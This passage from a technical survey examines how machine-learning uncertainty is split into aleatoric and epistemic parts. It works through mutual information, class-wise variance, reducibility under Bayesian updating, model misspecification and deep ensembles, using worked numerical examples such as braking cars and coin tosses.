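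The calculation is right, but whether it counts against mutual information depends on the meaning of "epistemic". The uniform belief should score higher if the word means how little the analyst knows about the coin. The identical faces should score higher if it means how much knowing the coin would improve the forecast, because learning which face the coin has determines every toss, while learning an ordinary coin's bias usually leaves the next toss uncertain. Between-model variance also ranks the identical faces higher, at 1/4 against 1/12 for the uniform belief, so switching to variance doesn't avoid the objection.

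A second property is that epistemic uncertainty should not change when a belief shifts without changing its spread. Wimmer and colleagues compare a bias spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. The between-model variance is 0.0133 for both, but the mutual information rises from 0.027 to 0.030 nats, or from 0.039 to 0.043 bits (base-2 logarithms). The paper prints 0.04 and 0.08 bits, which greatly overstates the change, but the property does fail. It fails because the factor $1/(2\bar p(1-\bar p))$ in the expansion grows as the average moves away from one half.

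Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information can fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean, but their definition of such a spread makes this impossible. Spreading the belief leaves the average forecast and its entropy unchanged. Because entropy is concave, spreading also cannot raise the candidates' average entropy. Mutual information is the first entropy minus the second, so it cannot fall. The paper's example compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the property. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim, as do Toure and Stephens.

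The objection to calling average conditional entropy aleatoric is that, like within-model variance, it reflects the learner's beliefs and not the true noise. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on increasing shares of two image datasets, from 1 to 100 per cent. They used ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian posterior around one trained network's weights. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the part labelled aleatoric started high and fell as data accumulated, even though the noise in the images was the same throughout.

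Wimmer and colleagues' last objection is to adding the two parts. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two share a scale and the total is a sum, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the outcome really is random. The entropy split avoids this contradiction only because mutual information is not at its maximum under a uniform belief. A designer therefore has to give up the sum, the common scale or the requirement that epistemic uncertainty be highest under complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues suggest treating total minus epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the true noise.

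### Class-wise variance

Sale and colleagues return to variance, but avoid numbering the categories. They replace one outcome with $K$ yes-or-no outcomes, one for each category, apply the law of total variance to each, and add the results:

$$\sum_k\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)=\sum_k\mathbb{E}[p_k(1-p_k)]+\sum_k\operatorname{Var}(p_k).$$

*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sets out the same formulas. Suppose one model gives pedestrian, cyclist and car probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and an equally probable model gives them 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The total variance, summed over the categories, is 0.48, of which 0.30 is within-model and 0.18 between-model. Pedestrian and cyclist contribute 0.09 each to the between-model part, and car contributes nothing, so an engineer can see which categories the models disagree on. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*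 (2024) also lets the sum account for the categories' relative importance.

Sale and colleagues prove that sideways shifts do not affect the between-model part. *An Isotropic Approach* adopts class-wise variance but overstates its advantage in saying that it avoids all the failings attributed to mutual information. Class-wise variance still gives the uniform belief a lower score than the identical faces.

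Insensitivity to location also has a drawback. Toure and Stephens point out that a category with an average probability of 0.01 can have a variance of at most 0.0099, however strongly the candidates disagree about it. They therefore score each category by its term in the expansion, $\operatorname{Var}(p_k)/(2\bar p_k)$, and accept sensitivity to location in order to make rare categories visible. Part of the gain comes from the approximation, because exact mutual information also goes to zero as a category becomes rare. When one candidate in a hundred gives the rare category probability 1 and the rest give it 0, the exact mutual information is 8 per cent of its two-category maximum, while the variance is 4 per cent of its maximum.

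Toure and Stephens tested the scores on grading diabetic eye disease, using 39,970 retinal photographs for training and testing and a system that could defer uncertain cases. Scoring by the grades that need treatment reduced their measure of error among the retained cases by 34.7 per cent relative to mutual information and 56.2 per cent relative to the variance baselines. Much of the gain over mutual information probably comes from focusing on those grades, since the scores for all the grades add up to roughly the mutual information. They also found that the quality of the approximate posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of uncertainty measure.

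### One law, many losses

Gruber and Buettner's generalised law shows how closely the entropy and variance splits are related. For a convex function $\varphi$, they measure the spread of a random quantity $X$ by its Bregman information,

$$B_\varphi(X)=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)]-\varphi(\mathbb{E}[X]),$$

which is the ordinary variance when $\varphi(x)=x^2$. They prove that

$$B_\varphi(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[B_\varphi(X\mid W)\big]+B_\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid W]\big).$$

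For categories, let $X$ be a list with a 1 for the category that occurs and 0 for the others. Its mean given $W$ is the candidate's forecast. If $\varphi$ is the sum of the squares, the law gives the class-wise variance split. If $\varphi$ is the sum of $x\log x$, it gives the entropy split, with mutual information as the last term. Both splits are exact for the same reason, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one.

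Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects, given current beliefs, from the best available action. For a single guess scored by squared error, that loss is the variance, as before. For a full probability forecast scored by log loss, the best action is to report one's own beliefs, and the expected loss is their entropy. Two people with the same beliefs but different decisions may therefore need different measures.

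For log loss, as for squared error, the between-part is how much learning $W$ would reduce the expected loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard mutual information as only a rough estimate of how much collecting more data would reduce that loss in the long run.

The loss in a real decision may be neither squared error nor log loss. Suppose braking for no reason has a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian has a loss of 20. Braking is then the better choice whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/21. Two equally probable models give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in one scene, and 0.01 and 0.09 in another.

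| | Models at 0.4 and 0.6 | Models at 0.01 and 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-model variance | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Expected saving from knowing the right model | 0 | 0.395 |

Variance and mutual information both rank the first scene higher, but in that scene the car should brake whichever model is right, so knowing the right model would not reduce the expected loss. In the second scene, the average probability of 0.05 is just high enough to justify braking, with an expected loss of 0.95. Knowing the right model would reduce this to 0.555, because the car could drive on if the probability were 0.01.

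Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, similarly argue that uncertainty measures follow from the choice of model and loss and need no separate axioms. For categorical outcomes, log loss gives mutual information, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, gives class-wise variance. Their decomposition has a third term for the discrepancy between the model and reality. Calculating it generally requires the true distribution, whereas the other two terms need only the model's predictions.

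## When the two parts are reducible and irreducible

The variance and entropy splits both divide the uncertainty of one prediction under the current posterior. As *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* and Alamri and colleagues point out, neither formula involves future data. Calling the between-model part reducible and the within-model part irreducible therefore requires a further argument about what happens as data accumulate.

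With more training examples, the posterior narrows until only one model is left. The between-model variance is then zero because there is no disagreement about the mean. The remaining model is the true one, so the variance it predicts is the real scatter of outcomes, which more data cannot reduce. This holds only if the learner updates by Bayes' rule, the data can separate candidate models that disagree about the input in question, and the model family contains the true process.

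### What new data do on average

Let $D'$ be data not yet collected. The law of total variance holds for any quantity with finite variance, so we can apply it to $m(W)$, the mean that a candidate predicts, with $D'$ as the conditioning variable:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m(W)\mid D)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(W)\mid D,D')\mid D\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[m(W)\mid D,D']\mid D\big).$$

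The left-hand side is the current between-model variance. The first term on the right is its average value after $D'$ is observed, and the second is the variance of the updated prediction. The second term cannot be negative, so on average the between-model variance falls, or stays the same if $D'$ could not change the prediction.

The within-model variance is the posterior average of a fixed function of $W$. If we update that average for every possible $D'$ and then average the results, we get the original value. So Bayesian updating is expected to reduce the between-model part and leave the within-model part unchanged, and to this extent the usual labels are right.

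Suppose a car has passed all eight braking tests so far, and an analyst who began with a uniform belief about its pass rate wants to predict the ninth. The Beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), is the standard form for beliefs about an unknown probability. The uniform belief is Beta(1, 1). Each pass adds one to $a$ and each failure adds one to $b$, so the posterior after eight passes is Beta(9, 1). The mean of Beta($a$, $b$) is $a/(a+b)$, so the analyst gives the next test a 0.9 probability of a pass. Each entry below is rounded separately.

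| | Now | After a pass (probability 0.9) | After a failure (probability 0.1) | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-model variance | 0.0082 | 0.0069 | 0.0124 | 0.0074 |
| Within-model variance | 0.0818 | 0.0758 | 0.1364 | 0.0818 |
| Predictive variance | 0.0900 | 0.0826 | 0.1488 | 0.0893 |

After eight passes, a failure raises the between-model variance by half. This is sensible because the passes had made low pass rates look unlikely, and the failure makes them plausible again. The between-model variance is guaranteed to fall only on average over the possible results.

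That average also uses the analyst's own probabilities for the next result. If the car's real pass rate is 0.5, the expected between-model variance after one more test is 0.0096, higher than it is now. The expected variance also rises for any other real pass rate below 0.765. Many more tests would still shrink the between-model variance towards zero, because the model family includes every pass rate. But if the real pass rate is 0.5, those tests would also raise the within-model variance, the part labelled irreducible, from 0.082 to 0.25.

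If $Y$ and the new data $D'$ are independent given $W$, the average reduction in predictive variance is the last term of the same equation, which cannot exceed the between-model variance.

Data that are relevant in some other way can reduce the expected squared error by more than this ceiling. In the earlier example of lorries passing a roadside sensor, the next hour's count had a variance of 11, and the between-model variance was 1 when $W$ was the average hourly rate. A second sensor covering the same hour has a covariance of 6 with the first. Even a straight-line prediction from its count would reduce the expected squared error by 36/11, or about 3.3. That is more than three times the between-model variance, because the second count carries information about that hour's traffic as well as about the rate. Part of the within-model variance is therefore reducible with a second sensor.

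All of this assumes that new data change the beliefs by Bayes' rule. An engineer who retrains a network on a larger dataset is not conditioning a posterior, so the equation guarantees nothing about the spread between retrained networks.

### Unlimited data from the wrong place

Young constructs a case in which the learner updates perfectly and the family contains the truth, but no amount of training data helps with the prediction. An input is either 0 or 1, and there is a hidden fair bit $J$. Every label at input 1 equals $J$. Labels at input 0 are fair coin flips, independent of $J$. All the training examples come from input 0, and the task is to predict a label at input 1.

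If we condition on $J$, none of the uncertainty is within-model, because $J$ determines the label. The mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, which is the whole entropy of the prediction. It is still $\log 2$ after a million training examples, because the coin flips at input 0 are equally probable under both values of $J$. A single label from input 1 would reduce it to zero. The variance splits into 0 within models and 1/4 between them, and the training data don't change this split either. A fleet that records only dry-road stops is in a similar position if dry braking provides no information about how its tyres behave on ice.

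Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that past tosses reduce uncertainty about a coin's bias, but not if someone may have swapped the coin since. If every toss uses a fresh coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1, the between-model variance for the next coin stays at 1/12 however many tosses we record.

In a noisy version of Young's example, a label at input 1 equals $J$ 90 per cent of the time. The label's entropy given $J$ is then 0.325 nats, and its mutual information with $J$ is 0.368 nats. Examples from input 0 still have no effect on the mutual information. Young proves that after $k$ observations at input 1 it is at most $0.6^k$ nats on average, so after ten observations the average is at most about 0.006 nats.

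Real datasets seldom exclude a region entirely, and Young also analyses partial overlap. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training inputs are 1, the mutual information does go to zero, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. If one input in ten thousand is a 1, a dataset of 7,800 examples has a 46 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the mutual information is still 0.368.

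Young concludes that two common commitments are inconsistent. The usual measure identifies epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, and so counts all of the $\log 2$ as epistemic. The usual definition, that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more training data, counts none of it. Young replaces the two classes with three:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains when $J$ is known;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove;
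- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

In the noisy example these are 0.325, 0 and 0.368 nats.

"Reducible" can be read as reducible by data of some kind, not necessarily by more of the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition is broad enough to allow this reading, and Young accepts that it makes the definition consistent with the measure. But "reducible" then means little more than that knowing $J$ would help, which mutual information already measures. An engineer still wouldn't know whether another thousand recordings from the same roads would be useful.

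Young also argues that researchers rely on the narrower meaning in practice, even if few would defend it when asked. They validate estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used method builds this shrinkage into its formula. These are fair examples. Young's complaint about active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, applies less widely. If input 1 is available for labelling, the method of Houlsby and colleagues selects it and resolves the uncertainty in one step. The complaint does apply to a team that responds to a high score by ordering more recordings of the kind it already has.

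### Cases where mutual information rises

Young makes the stronger claim that data from the training distribution generally increase mechanism-reducible uncertainty. This conflicts with the definition at the start of Young's own paper, under which the outcome $Y$ is independent of the training data once $J$ is known. Young's formula for the value of an observation can be rearranged to give the average fall in mutual information when $D'$ arrives:

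$$I(J;Y\mid D)-I(J;Y\mid D,D')=I(Y;D'\mid D)-I(Y;D'\mid J,D).$$

If $Y$ is independent of the data given $J$, the last term is zero and the mutual information cannot rise on average. In the two-region example it stays constant. The mutual information can rise on average only if $Y$ still depends on the new data when $J$ is known, as it does in both of Young's examples of a rise.

The simpler example has two independent fair bits, $J$ and $Y$, and a sensor that reports whether they differ. Before the reading, $J$ doesn't help predict $Y$, so their mutual information is zero. After the reading, $J$ determines $Y$, so their mutual information is $\log 2$. The entropy of $Y$ is $\log 2$ both before and after, but the reading moves all of it from the within-model part to the between-model part.

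The other example uses a function drawn from a Gaussian process. $J$ selects one of two versions of the process, which are identical for inputs between −3 and 3, where the training data lie. Outside that range, the function varies more widely in one version than in the other. For a query at 4, the mutual information between the outcome and $J$ rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 with 32. But $J$ does not determine the function itself, and the function's values inside the range are correlated with its value at 4, so the training data are informative about the outcome even when $J$ is known.

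If $W$ includes the function as well as $J$, the independence condition holds, and new data reduce the mutual information on average. The two unknowns are nested, and the part due to $J$, the outer one, grows while the total for both shrinks. The increase that Young measured is real, but it occurs because $W$ leaves out the function. When $W$ is $J$ alone, the part labelled aleatoric includes uncertainty about the function, which the training data steadily reduce.

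The flat and rising cases also suggest a test. If the training data cannot identify $J$, the mutual information should never fall, so a significant fall is evidence that they can. Young compared 2 training examples with 24, using 8,000 simulated datasets for each. The test detected no fall in any of ten runs with a pair of versions that the data could not distinguish, and detected one in all ten runs with a distinguishable pair. But the candidates must be known in advance so that the mutual information can be computed exactly. Failing to detect a fall is also only weak evidence that the data cannot identify $J$, because the same result can occur when learning is slow.

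### Uncertain weights, known function

Neural networks can satisfy the identification premise even though many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The between-model variance depends only on the predicted means, so the data need to identify only the function's value at $x$. If a prediction is $w_1w_2x$, unlimited data may show that the product of the weights is 6 without distinguishing 2 and 3 from 1 and 6, but both pairs give the same prediction, $6x$.

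Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works this out for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so in a network with no spare units, unlimited data leave a posterior spread evenly over all the orderings. Spare units add continuous freedom, because two copies of a unit can divide its output between them in any proportion. Scaling all the weights of one copy by $\sqrt{c}$ and those of the other by $\sqrt{1-c}$ makes the copies contribute fractions $c$ and $1-c$ of the original output. The sum of the squared weights is the same for every $c$, so a Gaussian prior on the weights does not single out one value. With five inputs and two copies, Rügamer's formula gives $c$ a standard deviation of 0.19 even with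 unlimited data.

Rügamer checked this with data generated by a network with five hidden units, on training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. For models of the same size, the variance of the prediction vanished as the training set grew, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant. Rügamer calls the leftover weight variance irreducible epistemic uncertainty and proposes adding it to the usual measure.

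This addition does not help with prediction. Rügamer proves that the between-model variance of the outcome is zero in the limit, and variance in the weights has different units from variance in a stopping distance. The addition does matter for methods that operate on the weights themselves. In one of Rügamer's experiments, a network learned a sequence of tasks using a method meant to preserve the weights that mattered for old ones, and correcting for the leftover variance helped it adapt.

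Young's example is more worrying for prediction because its candidates agree on every training input but disagree at the query. A large network can have both problems, with weights that never settle on single values and predictions that agree only where data are plentiful.

### Settling on the best wrong model

Suppose the updating is exact and the data are plentiful, but no model in the family is right. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) cites Berk's 1966 result that, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. If there is only one such candidate, the between-model variance goes to zero, just as it would if that candidate were true. The influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026)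 notes that more data generally do not fix a misspecified model.

Suppose stopping distance is exactly $0.1v^2$ feet at $v$ miles per hour, with no scatter. An analyst records stops at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 30 and fits a straight line with constant Gaussian noise of unknown variance. The closest line is $3v-15$, and its average squared gap from the curve is 45 square feet. As stops accumulate, the posterior therefore concentrates on that line, with a noise variance of 45.

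At 30 miles per hour, after 1,000 recorded stops, the within-model variance is about 45 and the between-model variance is about 0.18. An analyst using the standard labels would call 99.6 per cent of the variance aleatoric, although nothing in this example is random. The fitted line predicts a stopping distance of 75 feet, with a standard deviation of 6.7, but the car needs 90. Recording more stops would shrink only the between-model variance. Adding a squared term to the model would remove the error.

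The general reason is another small piece of algebra. Let $f(x)$ be the true mean, $\sigma_0^2(x)$ the true noise variance and $\mu(x)$ the mean that the model predicts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu(x))^2\mid x\big]=\sigma_0^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

A noise term fitted to the model's errors estimates the sum on the right. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that bias, the systematic error in the mean, therefore inflates aleatoric estimates and is missing from epistemic ones. They trained a deep ensemble on data with a single input. On the left of the input range, the true function oscillates rapidly and the data have almost no noise. The networks failed to fit these oscillations, but their predictions differed little from one another there, and the ensemble's noise estimate was substantial.

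Jiménez and colleagues accept Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point about the flexibility of neural networks, but reply that a second source of bias remains. Training on a finite dataset requires regularisation, which discourages complicated functions to keep the network from memorising noise, so predictions can be systematically wrong even if the family contains the truth. Unlike the error of the straight line, this bias should shrink as data accumulate, and the fitted noise should shrink with it. Part of a network's aleatoric estimate may then be reducible by adding ordinary training data. This may be one reason the aleatoric estimates in the experiments of Wimmer and colleagues fell as the training sets grew.

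Jiménez and colleagues advise engineers to check for bias on held-out data and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. The check is sound because held-out outcomes reveal errors in the mean that all the candidate models share. Treating the estimate as a lower bound is a reasonable precaution against bias, but the bound does not always hold. In Young's two-region example, the between-model variance is 1/4, and more training data would not reduce it.

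*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes this pessimism. It argues that a model's spread can be trusted at particular inputs if the model is "epistemically calibrated", a stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. It also proves that the spread of such a model cannot encode bias. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Calibration is a relation between predictions and real outcomes, so an engineer needs outcomes to establish it and cannot infer it from the split.

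### Data, capacity and computation

Alamri and colleagues argue that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which resource is added, because more data, a larger model and more computation remove different errors. They illustrate this with a classification problem that has known true probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes.

Logistic regression can fit only a straight boundary. Its predictions were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, and more data did not change this. Networks with only one or two hidden units had the same excess uncertainty even with 20,000 training examples, but wider networks eliminated it. Someone who had varied only the amount of data would have attributed the excess to noise.

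With 200 training examples, networks of intermediate width gave the forecasts closest to the true probabilities. The widest networks nearly memorised the training set and became overconfident. In a separate comparison, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made its forecasts both more uncertain and more accurate. A fall or rise in predictive uncertainty therefore does not by itself show whether a model has got better or worse.

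### Defining reducibility by what would change

Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty directly, as the change that new data would bring about. Their definition needs a loss, a learning method that turns data into a predictive distribution, and a policy for acquiring data. The loss determines the measure of uncertainty $h$, such as variance or entropy. Let $p_n$ be the present predictive distribution and $p_\infty$ the one that the method would reach with unlimited data acquired under the policy. Then

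$$h[p_n]=\underbrace{h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}\,h[p_\infty]}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,h[p_\infty]}_{\text{irreducible}},$$

where the average is over the data that the real source would produce. The method need not be Bayesian, and the model need not have any uncertain parameters, so the definition applies even to a single network.

In Young's noiseless example, the reducible part is zero if the policy samples only input 0, and $\log 2$ if it also samples input 1. For the straight line fitted to $0.1v^2$, the irreducible variance is 45 if future recordings cover speeds from 0 to 30. If they cover only 20 to 30, a different line fits best and the irreducible variance is 0.56. The policy matters here because the line is misspecified. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that, with a well-specified model and exact Bayesian updating, any policy that samples the whole input space densely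 should lead to the same limit.

The reducible part can also be negative. For the car that has passed eight tests, the predictive variance is 0.09. If its real pass rate is 0.5, the predictive variance will eventually rise to 0.25, so the reducible part is −0.16. If the real pass rate is 0.9, the reducible part is zero. The between-model variance is 0.0082 in both cases, because the analyst has seen the same eight passes. But the average of the reducible part over the analyst's Beta(9, 1) belief about the pass rate is exactly the between-model variance.

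Bickford Smith and colleagues prove the corresponding result for entropy. If the data would eventually single out one setting of the parameters, the average entropy given $W$ is a Bayes estimator of the entropy that will remain, and the mutual information is a Bayes estimator of the long-run reduction in entropy. Here, a Bayes estimator is the guess with the lowest expected squared error under current beliefs. The usual "aleatoric" and "epistemic" terms therefore estimate the irreducible and reducible parts, and they can be badly wrong when the beliefs are.

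To find out how wrong mutual information can be as an estimate of the true long-run reduction in entropy, Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on two problems with a correctly specified model and an exact posterior. In one, the model predicted tosses of a fair coin whose bias it did not know, starting from a Beta prior. In the other, it predicted draws from a normal distribution whose mean and variance it had to learn. They compared the estimate with the true reduction after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, averaging the squared errors over 50 random seeds. The estimates could be poor with few observations, but the error disappeared as the predictive distribution approached the true one.

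Suppose a fair coin is tossed, starting from a uniform prior on its bias. After one toss that lands heads, the predictive entropy is 0.637 nats and the average entropy given the bias is 0.500. The mutual information is therefore 0.137, which suggests that more tosses will lower the predictive entropy by that amount, but in the long run they will raise it to 0.693. After five heads in ten tosses, the mutual information is 0.040, but the true long-run reduction is zero.

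In the same test, mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next real observation alone would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is why mutual information works well in active learning, where the learner usually plans only a short way ahead. In the active-learning experiments they examined, mutual information selected better training data than total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They do not claim that this pattern always holds.

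Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating the expected reduction from a finite batch. This still requires a forecast of what the batch will contain, which usually comes from the model itself. The car that has passed eight tests would fail the analyst's simulated next test one time in ten, whatever its real failure rate.

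## The split in a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble replaces the posterior over weights with a small set of trained networks. The law of total variance applies exactly to that set. But the networks differ only in their random seeds, so calling the between-model part of the variance epistemic requires an argument that the spread between seeds resembles uncertainty about the true process.

### Five networks, one variance

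Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each of the $M$ networks separately on the whole training set and average the predicted distributions with equal weights. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution.

They also suggest adversarial training as an optional addition. At each step, the network also trains on a copy of the example shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

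For regression, the result is a mixture of $M$ Gaussians. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

Suppose five networks predict a slow car's stopping distance. Their means are 10, 12, 11, 9 and 13 feet, and their variances are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 square feet. The average of the variances is 20/5 = 4. The average of the means is 11, and the means differ from it by −1, 1, 0, −2 and 2, so their variance is 10/5 = 2. The predictive variance is therefore 4 + 2 = 6, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 feet. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which makes probabilities easier to compute and leaves the split unchanged.

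Some engineers omit the variance output, train the networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the error bar. In the example, this would give a variance of 2 instead of 6. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise and found that it worked less well than learning the variance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies networks that stand in for computer-aided engineering simulations. It evaluates an ensemble with no variance output and warns against treating the ensemble's spread as the total predictive uncertainty.

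### Dividing by five or by four

Statisticians usually estimate a variance from a sample by dividing by $M-1$, which in this example gives 10/4 = 2.5 instead of 2. The right divisor depends on the purpose. The formula above describes the mixture of these five networks, and its two parts add up to the mixture's variance only if we divide by $M$.

An engineer may instead want the variance $v$ of predictions over all the seeds that the training script could have used. Dividing by $M$ gives $v(1-1/M)$ on average, which is 20 per cent too low for five members. The missing $v/M$ is the variance of the ensemble's average prediction across different sets of $M$ seeds. Dividing by $M-1$ removes this bias.

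Neither divisor removes the noise. If the predicted means are independent Gaussian draws, the standard error of the estimated variance, relative to the variance itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}},$$

which is 71 per cent for five members. In the example, a 95 per cent confidence interval for $v$ runs from 0.9 to 20.6 square feet. Ten members would lower the relative standard error to 47 per cent, and it takes about 200 to reach 10 per cent. The within-model part is much steadier here, because the five predicted variances are so similar: its standard error over seeds is about 0.3, or 8 per cent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* also mentions this instability as a concern for the small ensembles that are practical with large networks.

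An alarm that triggers when the between-model variance at a single input exceeds a threshold therefore depends heavily on which five seeds the engineer used.

### The seed as the conditioning variable

The split conditions on the member, or equivalently on the seed $S$ that produced it. If we choose one of the five networks at random and draw a stopping distance from its Gaussian, the distance has a variance of 6. This is the sum of the average of the networks' variances, which is 4, and the variance of their means, which is 2. Each average over $S$ is a sum of five terms, so the split is exact and assumes nothing about how training works.

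But how a real car stops does not depend on which network we choose at random. Here the between-model variance measures the benefit of learning the seed, which the engineer can look up in the training script and which contains no information about the car. The usual interpretation works only if we treat the five networks as hypotheses about the true process, each with probability one fifth.

The between-member variance does have one meaning that needs no such hypothesis. For any actual outcome $y$,

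$$\frac1M\sum_m(y-\mu_m)^2=(y-\mu_*)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 ,$$

because the cross term cancels as it did in the proof of the law. If the car stops in 14 feet, the members' average squared error is 11 and the squared error of their averaged prediction is 9. If it stops in 20 feet, the figures are 83 and 81. The difference is 2 both times. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasting, notes the corresponding identity for classifiers: the variance of the class probabilities, summed over classes, equals the ensemble's improvement in Brier score over its average member.

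The between-member variance therefore equals the reduction in squared error from averaging the networks. It is unaffected by an error that all the members share, so it was the same for a miss of 3 feet as for a miss of 9 feet.

### Ensembles as empirical Bayes

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that the five networks are, in a sense, a posterior. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the training data instead of fixing it beforehand. One way is to choose the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data given the weights, averaged over the prior.

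The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the highest likelihood that any weights reach. If the prior may take any form, the marginal likelihood is greatest when the prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible. Suppose five trained networks all reach that maximum, and the prior gives each a probability of one fifth. Because their likelihoods are equal, the posterior also gives each network one fifth, and the ensemble's equal-weight average is an exact posterior average.

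The proof is correct, but it doesn't justify the size of the between-model variance. Any other distribution over the five best-fitting networks is an equally good prior by the same criterion. The between-model variance is 0 if one network gets all the probability, 4 if the networks that predict 9 and 13 feet get half each, and 2 if all five get equal weight. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't determine which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates. They add that one could call all of them too strong, because a prior that equals its own posterior makes Bayesian inference trivial. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) also describes the ensemble's prior as extremely strong, and proposes learning a somewhat weaker one for the final layer.

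The theorem also requires every member to reach the maximum likelihood exactly. Training often stops early or penalises large weights, so the members usually fall short of the maximum by different amounts.

An older argument keeps the prior fixed. As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recount, Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that under common priors most of the posterior lies near the best-fitting weights, so independently trained networks are rough samples from it. This is a plausible description of where the networks lie, but it doesn't establish that training finds each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Wild and colleagues, who also assumed a fixed prior, later concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless their members train jointly with a term that rewards diversity.

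Good test scores do not settle the question either. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite experiments by Taiga Abe and co-workers, who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matched its uncertainty estimates. If so, much of an ensemble's success on tests comes from better predictions rather than from disagreement between its members.

### Splitting a bootstrap estimate

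Jain and Bates compare the ensemble with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that does vary the data. They use the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring how much a fitted model depends on its sample, which repeatedly reweights the training examples at random and refits the model. Their weights, unlike those in bagging, leave every example with some influence. They then compute the mutual information from the refitted models' predictions, as if the models were posterior samples.

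For a neural network, each refit depends on both the reweighted dataset $D'$ and the seed $s$. If $p(D',s)$ is the resulting forecast, the bootstrap estimate splits exactly into

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D'}\mathbb{E}_s\,p\big)-\mathbb{E}_{D'}H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,p\big)}_{\text{data component}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,p\big)-\mathbb{E}_sH(p)\big]}_{\text{seed component}} .$$

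This split is nested, with the dataset as the outer unknown and the seed as the inner one. A deep ensemble estimates the seed component, but it uses the original dataset instead of the reweighted ones.

Jain and Bates measured all three quantities on four classification tasks: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs of everyday objects), ISIC (photographs of skin lesions), and AG News (news articles). For CIFAR-10 they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25, for a total of 650 networks. Training on ImageNet took more compute, so they used 10 in place of 25. The first two ratios in this table are slopes of lines through the origin, fitted over the test examples.

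| Dataset | Training examples | Data component ÷ seed component | Ensemble estimate ÷ seed component | Rank correlation, ensemble and seed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

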